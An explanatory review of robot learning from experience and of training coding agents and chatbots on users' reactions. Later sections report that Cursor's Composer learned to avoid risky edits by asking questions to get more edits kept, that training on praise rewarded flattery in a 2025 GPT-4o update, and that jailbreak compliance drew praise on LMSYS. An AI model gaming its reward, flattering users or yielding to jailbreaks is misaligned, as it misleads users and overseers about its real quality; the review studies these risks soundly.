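A robot's own failures are useful because they show which situations it gets into in its particular environment. But a robot that copied all its recorded behaviour would learn to repeat its mistakes, so the good actions must be separated from the bad. The bad action may come long before the visible failure. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a robot struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled metal filter that locks into an espresso machine, because it picked it up at the wrong angle earlier.

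### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were good

RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues introduced in November 2025, stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It works in rounds:

1. Robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
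3. Software uses these predictions to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative".
4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, and receives the label as part of its input.
5. When the robot next works, its input always includes the label "positive".

The reward depends only on how long an attempt takes and how it ends:

r = 0 at the last step of a success

r = −C at the last step of a failure, where C is a large number

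r = −1 at every other step

Amin and colleagues use no discount, so the return from any point in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The value function learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction, training directly on the outcomes of recorded attempts. They concede that this method is less optimal than a critic like HIL-SERL's, but they found it simple and highly reliable.

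The advantage compares the predictions at two moments, 50 steps apart. The robot takes 50 steps per second, so this covers one second of movement:

A = (sum of the rewards over the 50 steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, so V = −400. Fifty steps later it predicts 380, so V = −380. The rewards in between add up to −50, and the advantage is −50 − 380 + 400 = −30. The robot spent 50 steps getting 20 steps closer to the goal, so it lost 30 steps. If the prediction had fallen to 350, the advantage would have been zero.

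Whether −30 counts as positive depends on a threshold, ε, which the researchers set for each task. With a threshold of −40 steps the action is positive, and with a threshold of −10 it is negative. They generally chose ε so that about 40% of the robot's new behaviour counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded but was slow, they raised the threshold until only about 10% did. (In the software, they divide all these values by the task's maximum length, so that long and short tasks use the same scale.)

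Training then minimises

loss = −log π(a | o, ℓ) − α · log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

I = "positive" if A > ε, and "negative" otherwise

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, a is the recorded action and α is a weight. The first term trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action without a label, and the second trains it to do so with one. Instead of choosing α, Amin and colleagues leave out the label in a random 30% of examples. Their model can't calculate the exact probability of a movement, so they train it on a closely related quantity.

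An example with invented numbers shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter straight 30% of the time and tilted 70%. If 80% of the straight grasps earn a positive label but only 20% of the tilted ones do, straight grasps make up 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of the positive examples. A policy trained on these examples will therefore grasp straight about 63% of the time when it receives the positive label. The researchers can also exaggerate the difference between the policy's behaviour with and without the label. Doubling the label's effect would raise the 63% to 87%, but they found that high settings can lead to overly aggressive movements.

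If the advantages were exact, the new policy would be at least as good as the mixture of people and older policies that produced the data. But they are only estimates, and *SimPT* (2026) points out that RECAP's value function labels the same attempts it was trained on, so it can overfit to them. If it memorised every outcome, its predictions would always match what happened next, and every advantage would be zero.

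*SimPT* instead predicts the values for each attempt with a model that was not trained on that attempt, and smooths the predictions over time. In a test on a real robot that had to plug in an Ethernet cable from 25 starting situations, standard RECAP succeeded in 18, and the refined version succeeded in the same 18 and six more. If the two versions were equally good, all six differences would favour the same one only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, though the evidence comes from a single task.

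### What corrections can and cannot fix

RECAP labels every human correction "positive", whatever its estimated advantage. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops, keeps this rule. Amin and colleagues call the rule reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but the experiments in the previous section show that they don't always do so. Even a correction that only pulls the arm clear of danger would get a positive label.

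Amin and colleagues write that taking over to correct a robot disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In their view, corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it might not find alone, but they don't improve subtle aspects of its behaviour, such as speed. In the T-shirt task, corrections became hard to give as the robot approached the speed of the expert who had provided the demonstrations, so the researchers relied on the robot's own practice. An operator can see that a shirt has fallen on the floor, but would struggle to take over mid-fold and make the movement a little faster.

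### Coffee, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on espresso-making, laundry and box assembly. They counted a task as successful only if the robot finished within a time limit. In the table, the change in successes per hour is relative to the same model after it had learned from demonstrations but before it practised.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without / with corrections | Success rate after RECAP | Successes per hour |
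|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 / 429 | Above 90% | More than doubled |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 / 0 in each of two rounds | Above 90% | Up 50% |
| Folding a button-up shirt, after practice on 11 types of laundry | 500 s | 450 / 287 | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| Assembling a cardboard box | 600 s | 600 / 360 in each of two rounds | About 90% for folding the box and for labelling it | Doubled |

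The failure rate roughly halved on the espresso and button-up shirt tasks, but box assembly became slower after the first round and improved only after the second. In longer runs, the robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home over more than two hours, and assembled 59 boxes that a factory used to pack chocolates. These runs show that the robots can keep going for a working day, but not how often they made mistakes. At 200 seconds per coffee, a robot that fails one time in ten would fail almost twice an hour.

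The researchers also used RECAP to stop the robot from making one specific mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid the shirt flat in a position that often led to this mistake, and counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

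RECAP is slow to react to new problems because the researchers retrain the policy only after the robots have collected hundreds of attempts. The researchers also train a separate policy for each task, starting each round from the pretrained model to limit drift.

### A fleet that updates while it works

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated one policy shared by 16 two-armed robots while the robots worked on eight tasks. Four robots handled four grocery tasks: restocking shelves, putting misplaced items back, and loading a freezer and an open cooler. The other twelve brewed Gongfu tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes, with three robots on each task. These long tasks typically took three to five minutes and had five to eight stages.

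*SOP* (2026) describes Scalable Online Post-training (SOP), a system that connects a fleet of robots to one central learner. The robots upload their experience, the learner trains the shared policy on it, and each robot fetches the new version without waiting for the others. SOP doesn't require a particular learning method, and its developers tested it with HG-DAgger and RECAP. They report that useful training took a few hours and that performance grew almost in proportion to the number of robots.

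Wang and colleagues add a reinforcement learning method that can learn from experience as it arrives. Before deployment, the policy and its critic learn from demonstrations, attempts by older policies, and recordings of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. During deployment, the learner mixes this stored data with the robots' new attempts and any human corrections. It sends out a new policy every 50 training steps.

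The critic estimates Q(s, a) for short sequences of movements, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Robots in a fleet will have tried many actions in similar states, with very different results, so a second network predicts the whole range of values that the critic gives those actions. The critic's update then uses one point in that range, a quantile, as the value of the next state:

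target for Q(s, a) = r + γᴴ · Quantile_τ(values in the next state)

H is the number of movements in the sequence, and τ sets how optimistic the target is. Suppose the next state has ten recorded actions, and the critic values four of them at 0.2, three at 0.5 and three at 0.9. With τ = 0.8, the target uses 0.9, which assumes the robot will do as well as it did in its better attempts. With τ = 0.3, the target uses 0.2. The method lowers τ where the values are widely spread, because a high estimate is more likely to be wrong there.

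Wang and colleagues argue that predicting the whole range of outcomes preserves rare but repeatable successes, which a single estimate would blur. Replacing the range with a single estimate lowered the score on the long tasks from 0.91 to 0.78. But τ averaged only 0.52 in the training before deployment, which is close to the median, and a success that happens one time in ten hardly affects a median. The method clearly helped on these tasks, but perhaps not because it preserves rare successes.

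The critic's gradient also gives the direction in which a small change to the movement would raise Q. The pretrained model makes each movement from random noise in several stages, and passing the gradient back through all the stages takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Wang and colleagues instead use adjoint matching, which turns the gradient at the finished movement into a training target for each stage. RECAP's labels mark a grasp as good or bad but don't indicate which way to move the gripper.

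Each method had four hours with the fleet, or about 60 hours of robot experience. The table shows average scores (1 is perfect) for the two groups of tasks.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, before the four hours | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, after the four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 |

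Most of the advantage on the long tasks therefore came from learning during deployment. Wang and colleagues report a final average success rate of 95%, but this combines two measures. A grocery attempt either succeeded or failed, whereas a long task received a mark for each stage, with half marks for small imperfections or a single retry. A robot that completed seven of eight tea-making stages perfectly and failed the other would score 0.875, even if that failure made the tea undrinkable. The 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the long tasks succeeded.

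RECAP was also at a disadvantage because Amin and colleagues designed it to train specialists, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to eight tasks at once. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction of RECAP for its comparison because the official code was unavailable when the paper was submitted. Low scores for RECAP in other groups' papers may partly reflect such differences from the original version.

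Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety. With updates this frequent, a bad one could reach all 16 robots before anyone tests it.

### When the judge of success goes out of date

In RECAP, people judge every attempt. A reward classifier can save them this work, but it is itself a network trained on images of a particular place. If the lighting changes, it may miss successes or reward failures, and further training can then damage a policy that still works.

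Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured this on two tasks, pushing candy and stowing a medicine box, while changing the scene twice during training. They compared each classifier's judgements with an operator's confirmations of success, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. The fixed classifier's agreement fell to about 46% on the first task and 40% on the second. Their own system, EvoHIL, which kept updating its classifier, finished at about 96% and 91%. EvoHIL took time to recover, and after one change in the medicine-box task its agreement dropped to about 65% before rising again.

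EvoHIL updates the classifier as follows:

1. When the operator confirms a success, the image becomes a positive example. Every other image becomes a provisional negative example, even if the classifier judged it a success.
2. A new version of the classifier trains on these examples. The system accepts it only if it scores above 92% on examples kept aside for testing.
3. The classifier in use then moves a tenth of the way towards the new version, so that rewards don't change abruptly.

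The first rule prevents the classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes. If it could use its own judgements as positive examples, a false success would become evidence that similar images also show successes. The drawback is that real successes become negative examples whenever the operator misses them or the classifier spots them first. The researchers describe the effect as

P(confirmation | image) = q(image) · P(success | image)

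where q is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If q is the same everywhere, the classifier still ranks images correctly. But suppose the operator confirms 90% of successes in bright light and 50% in dim light. A certain success in dim light then has a 50% chance of confirmation, which is lower than the 54% for a bright image that has only a 60% chance of showing a success. The classifier would learn to prefer the doubtful one.

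Agreement with the operator is therefore an imperfect measure, especially since the confirmations used for the comparison came from the same pool as those used for training. The robot's success rate is better evidence. After a larger change of lighting, the full EvoHIL system succeeded 93% of the time at pushing candy and 73% at stowing the box. Without the classifier updates, those rates fell to 70% and 47%. HIL-SERL scored 20% and 15%, but EvoHIL also retrained its policy on recordings with artificially altered lighting, so only part of its lead over HIL-SERL came from the classifier. Each result comes from one selected policy, and the researchers warn that they did not test unseen kinds of lighting.

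EvoHIL also leaves old rewards in the replay buffer unchanged, so any mistakes the classifier makes after a scene change, before it recovers, remain in the training data.

*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a reward model that scores the robot throughout an attempt instead of only at the end. The system, ARHI, starts with a pretrained vision-language model, whose general knowledge often doesn't match what a particular robot does. It keeps the main network frozen and uses occasional human interventions to adjust the scores. Across six tasks, performance dropped 47.6% less under difficult changes of conditions than with the comparison methods, and people had to do 28.0% less work. The first figure is relative, so if another method lost 40 percentage points, a 47.6% smaller drop would be about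 21 points.

Both systems need someone to notice that conditions have changed and keep giving feedback until the judge catches up.

### Learning from the fleet's own successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, which needs no further corrections after an initial stage, so a fleet can grow without more operators ready to take over. Its developers first trained a policy for each task on demonstrations, then improved it with HG-DAgger. After that, up to 96 robots practised on their own, and each policy learned only from the robots' own actions.

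The method has no value function and never imitates a failed attempt. Instead, failures determine which successes the policy should study:

1. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten stretches that look most similar, using the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
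3. It adds a second of recording before and after each match, then makes these stretches more likely to appear in training.

The last step uses a priority, w, for each short sequence of successful actions:

new w = 0.88 · old w + the share of the sequence that the matches cover

If two sequences both start at w = 1 and one failure matches only the first, their priorities become 1.88 and 0.88, so training uses the first about twice as often. If robots keep dropping the charger at the same point, the policy trains more and more on examples of another robot getting past it.

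The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed any training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before fleet practice | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
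| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The policies also outperformed people operating the same kind of robot remotely, who packed the phone successfully in 75% of attempts. This is possible because the policies learn only from successful attempts, whereas people still make mistakes at the controls.

Performance depended heavily on which successes the policy imitated. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7% on phone packing. When the policy instead imitated a random selection of its own successes, it fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. The researchers had proved that random successes should also improve a policy, but their proof assumes a single small update on fresh data from the current policy, while real training repeats many updates on older data.

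With a fleet of only eight robots, the policy's performance fell below its starting level on both the stool and phone-packing tasks. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the fleet's size, so larger fleets collected more data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 96 robots learn more than 16 robots that practise six times as long.

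### What people still contribute

Most of the improvement came from human corrections, before the fleet began to practise alone. Averaged over the five tasks, the policies succeeded 36.3% of the time after learning from demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections with HG-DAgger and 97.3% after fleet practice. Corrections added 44.7 percentage points, and the robots' own experience added 16.3. The last few percentage points are often the hardest to gain, but these results don't show that a fleet could start from a poor policy and succeed without corrections.

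People also continued to judge every attempt. During one day of training, 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts, so the operators together had to label about 24 per minute. Labelling takes less skill than steering a robot, but the amount of work still grows with the fleet. The labels also have to be right, because if an operator marks a failed attempt as a success, the policy learns to imitate the actions from that attempt.

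Operators also reset the scene after each attempt, watched for danger and repaired robots. The researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 robots that day, including network failures, flat batteries and broken sensors. Software restarted individual robots while the others carried on, so faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' total time.

Commercial robots also still depend on people. One business that uses Physical Intelligence's models has a remote team that intervenes when its robots need help. The business told Physical Intelligence that π0.6, the model that RECAP improved, had raised success rates and reduced the team's fatigue. Developers could use a reward classifier for the labelling, but people would then have to check the classifier whenever a shop changed its lighting or rearranged its shelves.

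## Language models and coding agents trained on their users' reactions

Robot fleets still need people to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Coding assistants and chatbots can often learn without such labels, because people react to their output while using them. A programmer keeps or deletes a suggested line, and someone talking to a chatbot rephrases a question that it misunderstood. Developers can record these reactions and train on them.

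### Teaching autocomplete when to stay silent

Cursor's code editor includes an autocomplete model called Tab. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained the model in 2025 on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The company wanted to reduce unwanted suggestions, which break a programmer's concentration. Sometimes the code gives no clue to what the programmer will do next, and in those cases even a smarter model should show nothing.

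One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

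0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is +0.05 at a 30% chance of acceptance, so the suggestion is worth showing, but −0.05 at 20%, so it is better not to show it. One acceptance makes up for three rejections, which reflects Cursor's judgement of how much interruption a useful suggestion is worth. A company that wanted a 40% threshold could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

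Training then follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's adjustable numbers, θ, to raise the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = average of [r(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab did and r is the reward. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and it equals the ∇π / π in the COACH update. The user's keypress takes the place of the trainer's praise. Suppose Tab shows one kind of suggestion 100 times and users accept it 20 times. The acceptances push its probability up with a total weight of 20 × 0.75 = 15, and the rejections push it down with a total weight of 80 × 0.25 = 20, so the suggestion becomes rarer.

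The formula averages over actions that the current model takes. If an update cut the frequency of a bad suggestion from 50% to 5%, the old data would contain ten times as many examples of it as the new model produces, and training on that data would keep penalizing a suggestion the model now rarely makes. Developers can reweight old examples to compensate, but the estimates get noisier as the new model becomes less like the old one. Cursor therefore collects fresh data by releasing each new checkpoint to its users. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so an average cycle covered roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

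The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if they had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 253 of 790, and rejections would fall from 750 to 537.

Jackson and colleagues give no error bars, but an effect this large would be unlikely to arise by chance with so many users. The reward is also unusually clean, because programmers accept or reject each displayed suggestion within seconds. It doesn't measure whether the code was right, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it. And if Tab almost never makes a suggestion in some situation, it gets almost no evidence that programmers would now welcome one.

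### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands for a programmer. No single keypress shows whether an agent has done a good job, so Cursor uses later signals, including whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In each five-hour cycle, the company gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from conversations with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights.

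This live training supplements a much more conventional process. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions for the next version of the agent. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the better solutions. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for its difficulty. A real user makes each request once and sees one attempt, so a bad reaction may mean that the agent did poorly or just that the job was hard. This is probably one reason Jackson and colleagues found the live signal noisy and needed large batches of data to make progress. They add that training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

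Live use provides feedback from the person who made the request, which tests lack. That person is the best judge of what they meant, and real requests leave a lot unsaid. The tasks in Cursor's own benchmark come from its engineers' sessions, and their descriptions have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined.

Cursor tested the live loop on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions and compares the results. The trained version produced the following changes:

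| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These changes are small, and Cursor published neither the starting rates nor the number of users. If the percentages are relative and 80% of edits survived before, 81.8% would survive now. Detecting that difference requires about 7,300 edits with each version, by the usual statistical conventions. If 10% of conversations contained a complaint before, detecting a fall to 9.7% would require about 140,000 conversations with each version, and more if the same users appear many times. A company of Cursor's size can collect that much data, so the changes may well be real.

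These measures don't clearly show whether the agent got better at programming. The first two are close to what the training rewards, so they mainly show that the agent learned to do what was rewarded. An agent can also get more of its edits kept by attempting fewer difficult ones, and Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead. The shorter wait is an improvement users would notice, but it makes the other results harder to interpret, because people may complain less about a faster agent even if its code is no better. A stronger test would have independent reviewers judge finished work from both versions without knowing which version produced it.

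Even so, a gain of this size from one round of live training could be valuable if later rounds add to it, but the published test doesn't show whether they do.

### Turning complaints into better answers

Dissatisfied users often say what was wrong with a response. For example, a user who replies "Could you label the y-axis?" is pointing out a missing label, and a method that reduces this reply to a score of −1 loses that information.

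Retries with feedback made up 26.51% of the user messages that Jin and colleagues sorted in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Another 27.07% were opening requests, 40.40% moved on to something new, and 4.77% repeated a request without adding anything. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83.15% of messages. They averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests, so users were mostly pointing out a problem rather than restating the whole job.

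Jin and colleagues developed two ways to learn from these conversations, under the name RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction). In the version called *user-guided rewrites*, a language model reads the complaint and revises the answer that prompted it. The revision y⁺ and the original y⁻ then form a preference pair, as if a rater had compared them. The model also writes a short summary of what each user tends to want, called a persona. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, and maximises

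log σ(β · [log (π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

Every probability here depends on the conversation and the persona. π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the revision's probability and halved the original's. The bracket is then log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39, and σ turns this into 80%, the model's probability that the revision is better.

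The other version, *user-based rewards*, works even when the user didn't complain. The model writes 64 answers to a user's request, a reward model scores them using the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and measured how often its answers beat ChatGPT's original ones in held-out WildChat conversations. OpenAI's o3 model judged which answer the user would prefer. The researchers also tested Llama on two standard instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

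| Training | Beats ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

The second row matters most for judging what users contributed. Writing new answers to the same requests without using the complaints produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on WildChat and nearly all of the gain on the benchmarks. The content of the complaints added 5.7 points on WildChat, and 0.5 and 1.2 on the benchmarks. This fits the idea that user feedback mostly teaches a model what particular users want. Ten human judges preferred the RLHI models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but that comparison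 doesn't separate the value of the complaints from that of the extra training.

Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's stored answers with Llama's, so a user who asked ChatGPT to add statistics may appear to be complaining about a Llama answer that already contains them. They discarded revisions that scored worse than the original, which should remove some of these mismatches.

They had no collection of real conversations for reasoning, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts had marked the wrong steps, and had a simulated user make remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, a useful gain from feedback that never reveals the answer. However, the simulated users always pointed to a step that an expert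 had marked as wrong, while real users will sometimes object to a correct step.

### Learning from hindsight

Chatbots can usually correct themselves once a user has complained. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability as the source of the training signal, so their method needs no rewritten answer, reward model or preference pair:

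1. The model gives an answer y to a conversation x, and the user replies with a message o.
2. The same model reads x again, this time with o added as a "future user message" that should guide its answer.
3. Without writing anything new, it calculates how probable each token of its original answer is now that it has seen the reply.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the reply raised its probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

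The advantage of token number i is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for one word. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, and after reading the objection gives it 0.06. The advantage is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training strongly discourages the comma and the explanation that follows it. "YES" remains probable, so the model doesn't unlearn the correct part of its answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole sentence.

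Averaged over the tokens the model might have written, this is the same as reducing

loss = Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, o, earlier tokens))

The KL divergence measures the difference between the probability distributions of what the model would write before and after reading the reply. Training holds the second distribution fixed and moves the first towards it. Researchers call this *self-distillation*, because the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

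Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five measures of instruction-following, writing, reasoning and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The other two models improved only slightly. The researchers suggest that the method works best when a model is already good at interpreting replies. This makes sense, because a model that misreads a complaint will train itself on the misreading.

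To check whether imitation explained the gain, they also trained Qwen3-4B to copy the ChatGPT answers in the same conversations. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gain came from the users' replies rather than from ChatGPT's answers.

The method handles irrelevant replies fairly well. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message barely changes the probability the model assigns to the email, so the advantages are close to zero. When trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.6 on a test of following exact instructions, but it lost 0.6 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

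These tests used replies to answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the model learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. Correcting for this properly would require the probabilities that the original models gave to each token, which the dataset doesn't include. In a separate experiment on adapting to individuals, the researchers did update a model after every exchange, but another language model played the user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, that user's judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

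Such quick adaptation helps dishonest users as well as honest ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### The case that user feedback is too noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones in most of the stored conversations, to write new answers, then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate those answers. The table shows their results with WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

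| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaints | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training in the table, training on answers revised using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Vicuna did worse on WildBench after this training than with no extra training. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess what users have left unsaid, which helps with a vague question but hurts when the user has spelled out what they want.

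Some of the noise comes from errors in identifying which messages are feedback. The researchers labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. Only 61% of the messages that the model flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of the feedback that the researchers had labelled. Jin and colleagues used the larger GPT-4o to sort WildChat's messages, so their percentages may be more accurate, but those percentages still depend on a language model's interpretation of what users meant.

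Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They had models revise 1,000 answers that users had complained about in real conversations, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the successful revision in only 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A benchmark with a judge like this could miss most of the benefit of user feedback.

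The argument is plausible, but the figures for real conversations are shaky. Another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test, where the researchers planted known errors in good answers, agreement was 0.81. Feedback still helped, raising the large model's success from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. This is better evidence that complaints carry information that a model lacks. However, the feedback on the planted errors was always correct, and feedback from the public may not be.

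Bias in the judge also can't easily explain Liu and colleagues' results. They used GPT-4 with the same instructions to score both benchmarks, so the bias would have to hide the benefit on long requests but not on short ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised individual answers, and didn't train a model on the revisions and test its responses to later users.

Much of the trouble probably arises at that step. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% would. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given clear feedback and needs a revised recipe, but a model trained on that revision may start giving vegan recipes to everybody.

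RLHI's results support this explanation. Without quality filtering, user-guided rewrites improved on the starting model by only 2.5 points on WildChat conversations and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. With filtering, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points. The filters relied on reward models, a standard part of RLHF, so live feedback hasn't made those models unnecessary. User feedback seems most useful when a system can link it to the user who gave it and when something else checks it before it changes the model for everyone.

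### Who reacts, and what silence means

Reactions also come from unrepresentative groups of users. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users came to a website to compare chatbots and often tried to trick them. In that collection, the requests that earned praise were of lower quality than random requests. Many were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its own rules, and users praised the model for complying. In WildChat, the requests that earned praise were of the highest quality, perhaps because people were pleased to get a good answer to a difficult question. Praise can therefore be evidence of a good answer in one product and a harmful one in another. Training on praise can also reward flattery, as happened with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

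Users of the same product want different things. Jin and colleagues found that 49.9% of 5,000 WildChat users preferred long, informative answers and 36.0% preferred short ones. If the people who like short answers complain more often, a model trained on complaints will drift towards short answers, even though more users prefer long ones. Heavy users also pull the model towards their preferences because they contribute more conversations. Jin and colleagues trained one model on data from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from only 10, and the first model was better.

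Most algorithms do little to account for users who don't react. A WildChat conversation has 2.54 turns on average, and nobody replies to its last answer, so roughly 39% of answers get no reaction. The user may have left satisfied, given up or been interrupted. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues learns nothing from these answers, which is cautious but means that the model learns only from users who stay. When a user changes the subject instead of leaving, the method sometimes treats this as mild approval, particularly of tokens the model had been uncertain about.

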